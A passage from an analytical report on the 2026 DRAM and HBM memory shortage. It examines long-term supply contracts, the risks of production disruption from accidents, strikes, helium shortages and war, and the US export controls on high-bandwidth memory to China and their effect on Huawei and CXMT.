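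There is little evidence of actual orders. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (September 2026) still described the arrangement as a letter of intent and the 900,000 as a level that demand could eventually reach. The clearest case of actual supply is the HBM4 that Samsung is reportedly providing for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom accelerator, which OpenAI unveiled in June 2026. The quantity is unknown. OpenAI's total demand is also larger than its direct orders, because it uses memory in the accelerators and servers that its partners buy.

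The Deep Dive notes that contract prices surged after the announcement. The letters could have led other buyers to order early, but they took no chips off the market, since they did not oblige anyone to deliver any. Prices had already been rising for months, and cloud companies were expanding their servers at the same time, so it is hard to say how much difference the letters made.

### Who loses computing power

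Few organisations other than large cloud companies can pay in advance to secure DRAM for years. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 long-term agreements, which oblige customers to pay for a fixed volume whether or not they still want it. According to *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Earnings Call*, the customers were four very large companies, three medium-sized ones and a group of smaller ones from the car industry. The car companies' agreements generally run for three years and the others typically for five. The biggest agreements mostly capped the price of existing products at that quarter's level.

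By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements, backed by $32 billion in customer commitments, mostly cash deposits, according to 鲍. That averages $1.2 billion per agreement, although the largest customers probably account for most of the total. Customers had also claimed over 75% of Micron's output for 2027, so a university or young AI company has to buy from the remainder.

Smaller AI laboratories mostly rent accelerators, so a memory shortage would reach them through cloud companies, which could charge higher rents or give their largest customers and their own AI projects priority for new machines. TrendForce expects memory costs to give NVIDIA and other suppliers grounds for raising prices, and cloud companies could try to pass those increases on. A long rental contract would partly protect a laboratory until it needed more capacity or had to renew.

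Universities and governments that run their own computers pay the higher memory prices directly. If memory made up 20% of a server's price in 2025 and its cost has since risen 3.8-fold, with all other costs unchanged, the server is now 56% more expensive and a fixed grant buys 36% fewer of them. CSIS expects higher prices to reduce access to computing power for smaller companies, universities and even governments, and to widen the gap between them and the largest technology companies. It bases this on prices and contracts and does not measure lost computing power, but the arithmetic supports its conclusion for any buyer with a fixed budget. A public research centre with such a budget would have to ask for extra money or keep its old machines longer.

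## Sudden disruption: what could stop production

DRAM has been scarce since 2025 because demand has outrun supply, even though fabs are running normally at full capacity and shipments are growing. An earthquake or a war could also disrupt production by stopping fabs, which would make the shortage worse.

Scarcity and sudden disruption call for different preparation. Scarcity builds up over several quarters, so buyers have time to sign long-term agreements and producers can at least start building new capacity. If a fab loses power, a contract for its output is little use, and buyers need chips that are already in a warehouse or another fab with room to make the same product.

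A DRAM shortage uses up both inventories and spare capacity. TrendForce estimated that DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024 and only two to four weeks in October 2025. When every fab is running at full capacity, other suppliers cannot replace the output of one that stops. A stoppage in 2026 could therefore leave some buyers without chips, even if they would barely have noticed the same stoppage during the 2023 glut.

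A simple measure makes it possible to compare events of different kinds:

supply lost, in weeks of world output = share of world output stopped × weeks stopped

Fabs rarely return to full output at once, so the total loss includes output lost during the restart. Suppose a site with 10% of world output stops for four weeks and then recovers steadily over another four, losing half its normal output on average during the recovery. The world loses 0.4 weeks of output during the stoppage and 0.2 during the recovery, for a total of 0.6 weeks.

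### Accidents since 1993

On 4 July 1993 an explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's plant in Niihama, Japan, killed one person and stopped production of about 60% of the world's epoxy resin for chip packages. Gas had begun leaking from a solvent recovery drum, and the explosion happened while workers were trying to deal with the leak, according to *Explosion of a DMSO recovery drum*, an entry in a Japanese accident database. Within days, American distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte memory module that had cost $33, Tech Monitor reported at the time.

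Hardly any chip production was lost. Other resin makers had spare capacity, and most chipmakers held one or two months' supply. Sumitomo at first expected to be out of production for at least six months, according to Tech Monitor, but it restarted before the year ended. Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted* attributed the price rise to the anticipation of a shortage. World chip shipments were on course to grow 29% that year. Worried customers probably made things worse by ordering extra. American chipmakers took $112 of orders for every $100 they shipped in July, and only $100 by October. Large computer makers could draw on their stocks, but small firms that built a few dozen machines a day had to pay the new prices.

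The earthquake of 21 September 1999 killed more than 2,400 people in Taiwan and cut the power to the chip fabs in Hsinchu, about 100 km from the epicentre. The fabs stood idle for several days and lost many of the wafers they were processing, but most fabs were running close to normal within weeks. Memory prices jumped, but they had already been climbing steeply that summer, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the earthquake caused.

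The fire at SK hynix's Wuxi fab in September 2013 hit DRAM production more directly. SK hynix had 30% of the market and made half of its output there, according to Wang (2013), in *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*, so the fab made about 15% of the world's DRAM. Spot prices rose by roughly a fifth within days. Part of the fab restarted that week, but full recovery took months. If the fab lost half its output for ten weeks, for example, the world would have lost 0.75 weeks of DRAM supply, or about 1.5% of a year's production.

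Smaller disruptions are common. A power cut of about a minute at Samsung's Hwaseong complex on the last day of 2019 stopped some lines for two or three days. In early 2022, contaminated materials at two Japanese plants run by Kioxia and Western Digital spoiled at least 6.5 exabytes of NAND flash. After the Taiwan earthquake of April 2024, Micron said it would lose up to a mid-single-digit percentage of one quarter's DRAM supply. A 5% loss would equal about two-thirds of a week of Micron's DRAM production, or less than a fifth of a week of the world's.

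None of these accidents seems to have reduced the world's DRAM supply by much more than a week's production. That is reassuring about fires and power cuts at a single site, though less so in 2026, when stocks are thin. The accidents provide little evidence about the effects of losing many fabs at once.

### Helium and the Iran War

Like the resin explosion, the 2026 war with Iran disrupted the industry's supply of materials. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off helium from Qatar, which had produced about 30% of the world's supply. Chipmakers use helium to carry heat away from wafers. Neon is one possible replacement, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, according to a physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

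Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China then temporarily suspended helium exports from 10 July, which Hsiao interpreted as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*).

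Yet no fab is known to have closed. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting its plants. SK hynix had said in March that there was "almost no chance" of harm, because it had several suppliers and enough stock. The company had reason to reassure its customers, but its record third-quarter profit suggests that it was right. By mid-July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Chipmakers can also outbid most other users, since helium is a small part of the cost of a wafer.

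A supplier's share of a material is a poor guide to how many chips would be lost if that supplier stopped deliveries. In both 1993 and 2026, the industry lost a large share of its supply of a material but kept its fabs running because it had stocks and could buy elsewhere. The outcome would have been worse if the remaining suppliers had been running at full capacity, as DRAM fabs are now.

The war also showed that seemingly unrelated materials can run short together. *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that South Korean refineries cut output because they were unsure of their supply of Middle Eastern crude oil, which led to a shortage of the high-purity carbon dioxide that chipmakers need. A fab with several suppliers of both helium and carbon dioxide may still depend on one strait for both gases. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*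 (St. John, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials in October. The US government had sold its federal helium reserve two years earlier.

### Strikes over the profits of the shortage

The shortage has also made strikes more likely, because workers want a share of record profits and have more leverage when order books are full. In September 2025, SK hynix agreed to pay employees 10% of its operating profit as bonuses for a decade. Samsung's unions then asked for 15%, along with other changes, and planned an 18-day strike from 21 May 2026.

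The unions had held a one-day walkout in April. *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026) reports that memory output fell 18% on the affected shift. Wccftech's *Samsung Strike Could Deepen DRAM Crunch* attributes that figure to the union, which had an interest in a large number. Even so, it is much lower than the 58% the union gave for Samsung's foundry lines, which make other companies' processors and need more labour. When a union called a one-day strike at Samsung in 2024, DRAMeXchange expected no effect on production, partly because fabs are so automated.

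An 18-day strike is harder to judge, because machines need maintenance. Estimates of the damage vary with what the machines would do without it:

| Assumption | World output lost |
|---|---|
| Samsung's DRAM output falls 18% for 18 days | 0.2 weeks |
| It stops for 18 days and restarts at once | 1.0 week |
| It stops for 18 days, then recovers steadily over 36 | 1.9 weeks |

The 36-day figure comes from a warning, reported by Wccftech, that recovery could take twice as long as the strike. TrendForce's *Samsung's May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026) cites South Korean media reports that analysts expected a 3–4% disruption to DRAM. If that means 3–4% of a quarter's world output, the loss equals about half a week of world production, which is plausible for a fab that keeps running with fewer people. TrendForce also reported that other analysts thought a serious stoppage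 unlikely because safety rules for toxic gases and chemicals limit what a strike can halt.

The union called off the strike in May after last-minute talks, and Samsung agreed to a bonus pool of 10.5% of its chip division's operating profit, according to The Star's *Micron's Taiwan unions threaten strike over bonus dispute* (2026). By then, the threat had already led Samsung to feed fewer wafers into its lines, since wafers stranded partway through production can be worth $20,000 each. It had also pushed up DDR4 spot prices in the world's biggest electronics market by 20% in a week, according to Saleem in *Samsung's Looming Union Strike Is Already Creating Mayhem*.

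Some observers pointed out that a slowdown might even help Samsung by raising prices. If Samsung lost 5% of its output, world supply would fall 1.9%. If buyers cut their purchases by only 0.3% for each 1% rise in price, the price would then rise about 6%, and Samsung's revenue would rise about 1% even though it sold fewer chips. Contracts that cap prices would reduce that gain. But a producer that does not bear the full cost of a stoppage has less reason to pay for spare sites or extra stock.

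The dispute then spread to Taiwan. Micron offered its workers there a one-off bonus of 68 months' pay, but the union wanted 83 months' pay and regular payments tied to 15% of profit, according to Kommersant's *На Тайване впервые началась забастовка сотрудников полупроводниковой отрасли* (2026). At the Taoyuan site, 1,994 of the 2,012 members who voted backed a strike. TrendForce warned that yields could suffer if engineers stopped monitoring the process, according to The Korea Daily's *Micron Taiwan Strike* (2026). The Straits Times' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026) describes the Taichung union as representing Micron's largest operation on the island. That union settled the day before the strike, according to Han's *Micron's Taichung union deal eases Taiwan DRAM strike risk* (2026). Taoyuan's workers walked out on 22 October, in the first strike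 in Taiwan's chip industry, but limited it to one day to avoid interrupting production.

Two other events in 2026 had little immediate effect on production. A fire and gas leak at an SK hynix plant injured seven people and forced thousands to evacuate, but the company said its memory lines were unaffected, according to *SK Hynix Evacuates Thousands Of Workers At Chip Plant After Fire* (2026). In June, a strike by South Korean concrete drivers disrupted work on new fabs, according to Chen's *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (2026). Delays to new fabs don't reduce the current supply of chips, but they can prolong the shortage.

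### Where one event could stop several fabs

Earthquakes, grid failures and wars can disrupt several companies in the same place at once, whereas fires and strikes usually affect only one. The companies' revenue shares, used as a stand-in for output, and their disclosures about their sites give a rough estimate of each place's importance. Samsung makes all its DRAM in South Korea. SK hynix makes about two-thirds of its DRAM there and most of the rest in Wuxi, China. Micron makes about 60% of its output in Taiwan, according to Kommersant.

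| Place | Share of world DRAM | Supply lost if it stopped for 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 57% | 7.4 weeks |
| Taiwan | 15% | 2.0 weeks |
| SK hynix's Wuxi fab | 9% | 1.2 weeks |
| Micron's fabs outside Taiwan, mainly in Japan | 8% | 1.1 weeks |

HBM supply depends even more on South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix earned about 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they make the DRAM dies for their HBM in South Korea. Much of the remaining HBM comes from Micron's fabs in Taiwan.

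The Korean fabs lie south of Seoul, roughly 70 to 150 km from the border with North Korea. Most of the North's artillery cannot reach that far, but its largest rockets and short-range ballistic missiles can. A strike could stop production without hitting a cleanroom, because a fab depends on electricity, purified water and a steady supply of gases. Even a brief drop in voltage can ruin wafers that have been in process for weeks. Several fabs often share transmission lines or reservoirs, so damage to a single line or reservoir could stop all the fabs that depend on it.

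Taiwan's fabs are also vulnerable to power loss. The island imports nearly all its fuel and has typically kept less than two weeks' supply of liquefied natural gas, so a blockade could stop the fabs without an attack on them. Water shortages develop more slowly. During the 2021 drought, the government cut irrigation to farms and chipmakers hired tanker trucks. Micron's fab in Japan is on a separate grid and could keep producing if Taiwan's fabs stopped, although Japan also has earthquakes.

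DRAM makers also depend on outside suppliers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features of new DRAM. If it stopped deliveries, existing fabs could keep running for a while, but new ones would be delayed, and repairs would become harder as spare parts ran out. Nitto Boseki of Japan dominates the supply of a glass cloth used in chip packages, and by early 2026 it could not meet demand. Governments can also interrupt such supplies, as Japan did in 2019 when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea.

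### What a war might cost

Published estimates of a war's cost cover the whole economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion in its first year, or 10% of world output. It assumed that the United States would join the fighting, Taiwan's chip exports would stop, and trade and financial markets would suffer badly. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost 5% of world output. In 2022, Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. Rhodium's figure is much lower partly because it leaves out sanctions and most knock-on effects.

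Bloomberg Economics estimated that a full-scale war in Korea would reduce world output by about $4 trillion, or 3.9%, in the first year. The scenario includes the loss of much of South Korea's chip production, along with disrupted shipping and falling markets.

These figures do not show how much of the damage would come from memory. They also predate the shortage and do not include the likelihood of war. For DRAM alone, a war in Korea would be far worse than one in Taiwan, even though Bloomberg's total for Taiwan is more than twice as high. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced processors, so a war there would also leave accelerator makers without processors to use with their HBM.

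A war, or the damage it caused, would probably last longer than the 13 weeks in the table. If half of South Korea's DRAM capacity were out of use for a year, the world would lose almost 15 weeks of output, several times what suppliers had in stock in October 2025.

### How long would stocks last?

For a smaller disruption, stocks could make the difference. Suppose fabs making 20% of the world's DRAM stop for 13 weeks, and that supply had matched demand until then. The world loses 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 weeks of output. If all buyers drew on a common stock, it would last as follows:

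weeks covered = stock in weeks of world demand ÷ share of output stopped

A stock equal to four weeks of world demand would cover the gap for 20 weeks, longer than the 13-week stoppage. A one-week stock would cover it for five weeks, leaving the world 20% short of DRAM for the other eight. If the fabs took another 13 weeks to return steadily to full output, the total loss would be 3.9 weeks of world demand, almost all of the larger stock.

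Buyers do not have a common stock, however, and producers favour their largest customers. Suppose that large buyers use 60% of the world's DRAM and hold 80% of the stock, leaving small buyers with 40% of the use and 20% of the stock. Small buyers would run out much sooner, especially if producers filled large customers' orders first:

| Total stock, in weeks of world demand | Everything shared evenly | Small buyers, if all deliveries fall by 20% | Small buyers, if they bear the whole loss |
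|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1 week |

In the last column, small buyers lose half their normal deliveries. If world stocks equal four weeks of demand, small buyers use up their share after four weeks and have only half their usual supply for the remaining nine. Large buyers still hold stock equal to 3.2 weeks of world demand, more than the 2.6 weeks' worth lost in the whole stoppage. Hospitals or carmakers could therefore run short even though world stocks would cover the loss.

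Stockpiling out of fear would widen the gap. If every buyer reacted to the news by trying to add one week of stock, as customers seem to have done with resin in 1993, demand would rise by a week of world output just as 2.6 weeks of supply disappeared.

The calculation also assumes that all DRAM is interchangeable. DDR5 modules in stock cannot replace the HBM missing from an accelerator, and neither type can be used in a car designed for an older chip. If the fabs that stopped made most of the world's supply of one type, buyers of that type could run out within weeks while total stocks still seemed adequate.

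## Memory as leverage: export controls and Chinese countermeasures

Governments can also cut off memory deliberately. Since the end of 2024 the United States has blocked sales of HBM to Chinese companies, including HBM that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea, to hold back China's production of AI accelerators.

Such a policy works only at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that a state can close to others with little harm to itself and that they cannot quickly replace. Dependence alone is not enough. The United States relies heavily on Korean DRAM, but South Korea could withhold it only by giving up one of its largest export industries and endangering its main military alliance. Few people would believe a threat to cut off supply.

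### Which parts of the memory industry are chokepoints?

| Supply | Who could cut off whom | Cost to the state that does it | The target's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | US and South Korea could cut off China | Low while HBM is sold out | CXMT's HBM, with poor yields, or slower types of DRAM |
| Conventional DRAM | US and South Korea could cut off China | High, because factories in China assemble many of the world's phones and PCs | CXMT, for part of the demand |
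| Conventional DRAM | China could cut off the US | Low | Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which already supply nearly all of it |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | The Netherlands could cut off China, and has | Lost sales for ASML | None before about 2030 |
| Machines for bonding stacked dies | The Netherlands and Austria could cut off China | Lost sales for a few toolmakers | Chinese machines in development |

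HBM and ASML's machines come closest to meeting the test. Other customers will take any HBM that producers cannot sell to China. In the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16 GB stacks, according to Epoch AI. At $15 a gigabyte, these would be worth about $3.1 billion, less than half a percent of the DRAM revenue expected for 2026. Samsung probably lost the most business under the U.S. rule, since it had made much of this HBM, while American companies lost few sales.

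Export controls on production tools have had mixed results. In 2018 the United States put the Chinese DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua (JHICC) on the Entity List, which meant that exports to it needed a licence. American toolmakers withdrew their staff, and work at JHICC's new fab largely stopped within months. But JHICC survived and is now working on an older generation of HBM, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026).

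The machines for stacking dies are easier to obtain. Epoch AI lists American controls on the tools that fill holes with metal to form the vertical wires, but none on those that cut, align and bond the dies. Lam Research of the United States faces controls on its tools for etching the holes, while Tokyo Electron of Japan does not. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Tom's Hardware reports that Naura and Maxwell, two Chinese toolmakers, are developing machines to assemble HBM. The West may therefore soon lose the chance to use this step as a chokepoint.

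### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the rule on 2 December 2024. Its stated aim was to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production", according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese accelerators relied on imported HBM, and until then Chinese companies could buy it freely. The rule covers any memory stack above 2 GB per second per square millimetre, calculated as follows:

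bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack in GB per second ÷ area of the stack in mm²

All HBM in production in 2024 exceeded the BIS limit of 2 GB per second per mm², while conventional DRAM was far below it. An HBM4 stack with a bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second would reach 13.7 if it covered 120 mm², almost seven times the limit. A 70 mm² chip on an eight-chip DDR5 module with a total bandwidth of 51 GB per second reaches only about 0.09. BIS divided bandwidth by area so that designers could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

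American export law also covers goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. HBM producers everywhere use American chipmaking machines, so Samsung and SK hynix need a US licence to ship HBM from Korea to China. BIS normally refuses a licence if the buyer or its parent has its headquarters in China, even when the HBM is bound for a third country. It normally grants one to foreign companies operating in China. American and allied companies can send slower HBM, below 3.3 GB per second per square millimetre, to trusted packaging plants in China without a licence. They must keep track of the stacks that come back.

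The HBM limit does not apply to stacks packaged with a processor. BIS judges the resulting accelerator mainly by its processing performance. China can therefore legally import HBM inside any accelerator that the US allows, but not as separate stacks.

The same rule changed how BIS defines advanced DRAM, which determines when a toolmaker needs a licence to supply a Chinese fab. According to the law firm Covington (2024), the previous limit was a feature size of 18 nanometres, and the new definition covers cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres and chips that store more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In today's 6F² layout, a cell of that area has features of about 17.8 nanometres, almost the same as the old limit. In the 4F² layout that CXMT is developing, the features would be about 21.8 nanometres, so CXMT cannot avoid the controls by packing larger features more tightly.

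BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List on the same day and applied stricter controls on foreign-made tools to 16, including JHICC and the memory maker SwaySure. It did not add CXMT. According to CSIS, an end-use rule covers CXMT's suppliers instead, so they need a licence mainly when they know their equipment will help make advanced DRAM.

### How the rules have changed since

In January 2025 BIS widened the definition of advanced DRAM again, adding dies with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in an HBM stack. It also told contract chipmakers to assume that an advanced processor is a restricted accelerator unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher for packages without HBM, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, because BIS treats HBM as a sign that a chip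 is for AI.

The rules for complete accelerators have changed direction several times. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed for China with 96 GB of HBM, then allowed them again that summer. On 8 December President Trump announced that China could also buy the much faster H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for accelerators with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second and processing performance below a set limit. Exporters must certify that the exports will not delay deliveries to US customers and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers.

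An H200 has 141 GB of HBM, so about 163,000 of them would carry as much HBM as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese producers in 2026. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from IAPS, a think tank that favours tighter controls, argues that the exports would dramatically improve China's capabilities even with the 50% cap. The effect depends on how many H200s China buys, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

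Two later changes dealt with Chinese companies that obtain computing power abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced accelerators to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether the subsidiaries had ever been free to buy them. The 2024 rule already covered HBM sold to these subsidiaries.

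In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for accelerators that will give Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 NVIDIA H100s. The rule does not apply to HBM sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it narrows the ways contract chipmakers can show that a processor is not a restricted accelerator. It also adds licence requirements for accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears dealers there could pass them on to China.

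### How far HBM limits Huawei

Huawei, the telecoms company that also designs the Ascend accelerators, is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with memory from several sources:

| Ascend model | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably LPDDR from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
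| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese-made HBM, and half use no HBM. Huawei has adapted its designs to the memory it can get. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 TB per second, compared with 4 TB per second for the 950DT, so Huawei sells it for processing prompts, which needs less bandwidth than generating answers.

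Together the 1.5 million chips have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. NVIDIA's output for the year is equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. These figures are estimates from a model. Epoch AI infers the smuggling figure from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative. However, the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

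HBM is the main limit on Huawei's accelerator output only if Huawei can get enough processors. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes those processors, would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, and that Ascend accelerators would need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. A wafer holds roughly 140 of the 400 mm² dies used in the Ascend 950. If only 30% of the dies worked and each accelerator used two, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 5 million accelerators a year, over three times Huawei's expected output of 1.5 million. The 30% yield is a guess, but processors would limit Huawei to 1.5 million only if the yield were below 10%.

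Chinese chip designers are also paying heavily for HBM. It can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), and Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%. Export controls don't explain all of the increase. TrendForce reports that the price of the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to over 80,000 during 2026, although the chip probably contains no HBM, and the worldwide DRAM shortage would have made it more expensive even without the controls.

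The 2024 rule has not yet had its full effect because stockpiled HBM has supported Huawei for two years. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could remain at around 1% of NVIDIA's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese producers could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

HBM should become a less important cause of the gap as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI divides the gap into two factors:

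ratio of computing output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese producers, and 2.7 times as much computing power for each gigabyte, which together give it about 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 the two ratios should be 11 and 9, which would reduce the overall advantage to about 100 times. Huawei would still be far behind, but increasingly because SMIC cannot match the processors that TSMC makes for NVIDIA. A US decision to sell HBM to China again would therefore help Huawei more in 2026 than in 2028.

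### CXMT's HBM in late 2026

When CXMT sent Huawei its HBM3 samples in 2025, analysts placed CXMT three to four years behind the leaders, according to DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In January 2026 TrendForce found that technical problems and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying mass production. Progress seemed to have sped up by August, when The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was already making HBM3E, the next version, in small quantities.

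In October, however, Reuters's sources said CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year with a yield of only 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. The August report probably referred to test batches. Huawei also has its own memory designs, HiBL and HiZQ, but it has not disclosed who makes them, according to TrendForce.

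The lower the HBM yield, the more conventional DRAM a manufacturer gives up for each gigabit of HBM. If CXMT's HBM yield is 25% instead of the 70% in the earlier example, its trade ratio is about 8 instead of 3. It would then have to sell HBM for about $16 per gigabit, nearly ten times the average 2026 price, to earn as much from a wafer as from conventional DRAM at $1.90. CXMT is probably giving up a good deal of money to make HBM, and government policy and the needs of Chinese chip designers explain this better than profit does.

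Export controls on HBM also affect buyers outside China. They keep Korean HBM available to other countries, but they give CXMT a reason to shift production to HBM from conventional DRAM, which is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI uses an estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, half of the 60,000 that Digital Today reported. The lower figure is about a tenth of CXMT's capacity, or around 1% of the world's DRAM production.

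### Japan, Micron and the Korean fabs in China

Japan used similar pressure in July 2019. During a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual export licences for three chemicals that South Korea needed for chips and displays: photoresist, fluorinated polyimide and hydrogen fluoride. Japan cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating. South Korea bought over 90% of its photoresist and fluorinated polyimide from Japan, and about 44% of its hydrogen fluoride.

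Japan's export restrictions did not stop Korean chip production. Japan approved some shipments within weeks, and Samsung found photoresist in Belgium. Korean companies paid for extra stocks and testing, but Japanese suppliers bore much of the lasting cost. South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020 as Korean producers such as Soulbrain took over. South Korea continued to buy most of its photoresist from Japan because photoresist is harder to make. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its hydrogen fluoride makers had lost much of the Korean market.

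China used access to customers, rather than supplies, as leverage against Micron. In May 2023 the Chinese internet regulator announced that Micron's products had failed a security review and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Many observers took this as retaliation for Washington's restrictions on chipmaking tools for China seven months earlier. Micron estimated that a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue was at risk. It tried to repair relations by promising 4.3 billion yuan for its packaging plant in Xi'an, but reportedly decided in 2025 to stop selling server chips to data centres in China.

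The ban on Micron did China little harm because memory was in oversupply and Chinese companies could buy from Samsung, SK hynix and domestic producers. The same measure would be less effective in 2026 because the shortage has shifted leverage from buyers to sellers. Micron can now sell everything it makes to other customers, while a Chinese data centre would have trouble finding another supplier.

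The United States has also used its control over chipmaking tools against its allies' factories in China. Its October 2022 restrictions would have stopped SK hynix's Wuxi fab and Samsung's NAND flash plant in Xi'an from importing many tools, but Washington exempted them for a year and then indefinitely. In August 2025 it announced that it would end the exemption on 31 December. Shortly before that date it granted licences for 2026, so the companies now depend on annual approval.

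The Korean companies were affected most, because they faced uncertainty about plants worth billions of dollars. SK hynix went ahead with its upgrade of Wuxi but is building its main new fabs in Korea. The US government had good reason not to close a fab that makes about 9% of the world's DRAM. Without new tools and parts, the fab would gradually have fallen behind and lost output. Prices would have risen for all buyers, including American ones, so the fab does not meet the requirement that closing a chokepoint should cost little.

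### Delay, substitution and retaliation

There is good evidence that the HBM controls are slowing Huawei. Chinese negotiators reportedly asked Washington to relax them during trade talks in August 2025, which they would be unlikely to do if the controls had no effect. The evidence that the controls are slowing Chinese AI as a whole is weaker, because Chinese companies can also use imported H200s, smuggled accelerators and data centres abroad. Washington has undercut the controls by approving sales to China of accelerators that contain HBM.

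Critics reply that the controls push China to replace foreign suppliers sooner. In May 2025, NVIDIA's Jensen Huang called American chip controls a failure and argued that they had spurred Chinese competitors. Huang has an interest in opposing the controls because NVIDIA loses sales under them, but CXMT's behaviour supports at least part of his argument. CXMT would have much less reason to make HBM at a 25% yield if Huawei could buy it from Samsung.

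Some of this substitution would have happened without the controls. CXMT was developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters, and BIS notes that China has wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades. Japan's controls on exports to South Korea suggest that the speed of substitution depends on how difficult the product is to make. South Korea replaced much of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about two years, but not its photoresist. HBM is closer to photoresist in difficulty, and China also faces restrictions on the tools for making it.

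Epoch AI tested an optimistic case in which China increases the wafers it uses for HBM 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei's output in 2030 would still equal only 12–18% of what NVIDIA is expected to produce in 2028. If that is roughly right, the controls will have gained the United States several years, even if they also made CXMT start sooner. The forecast assumes that China remains without advanced lithography machines, so it is less informative about the 2030s, when a Chinese HBM industry built under the controls could compete for customers abroad.

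Retaliation is the stronger objection. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued the HBM rule, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban raised prices for American buyers, who turned to suppliers in other countries and to shipments routed through third parties, but it is not known to have stopped any DRAM production.

Rare earths gave China more leverage because it dominates their refining and other countries need years to build replacements. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China responded in October with sweeping licence requirements for rare earths, including special scrutiny of exports used to make advanced processors and some types of memory. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The United States kept its HBM controls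 but had to suspend the ownership rule because it depended on Chinese rare earths.

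## Trusted supply: whether to buy Chinese memory

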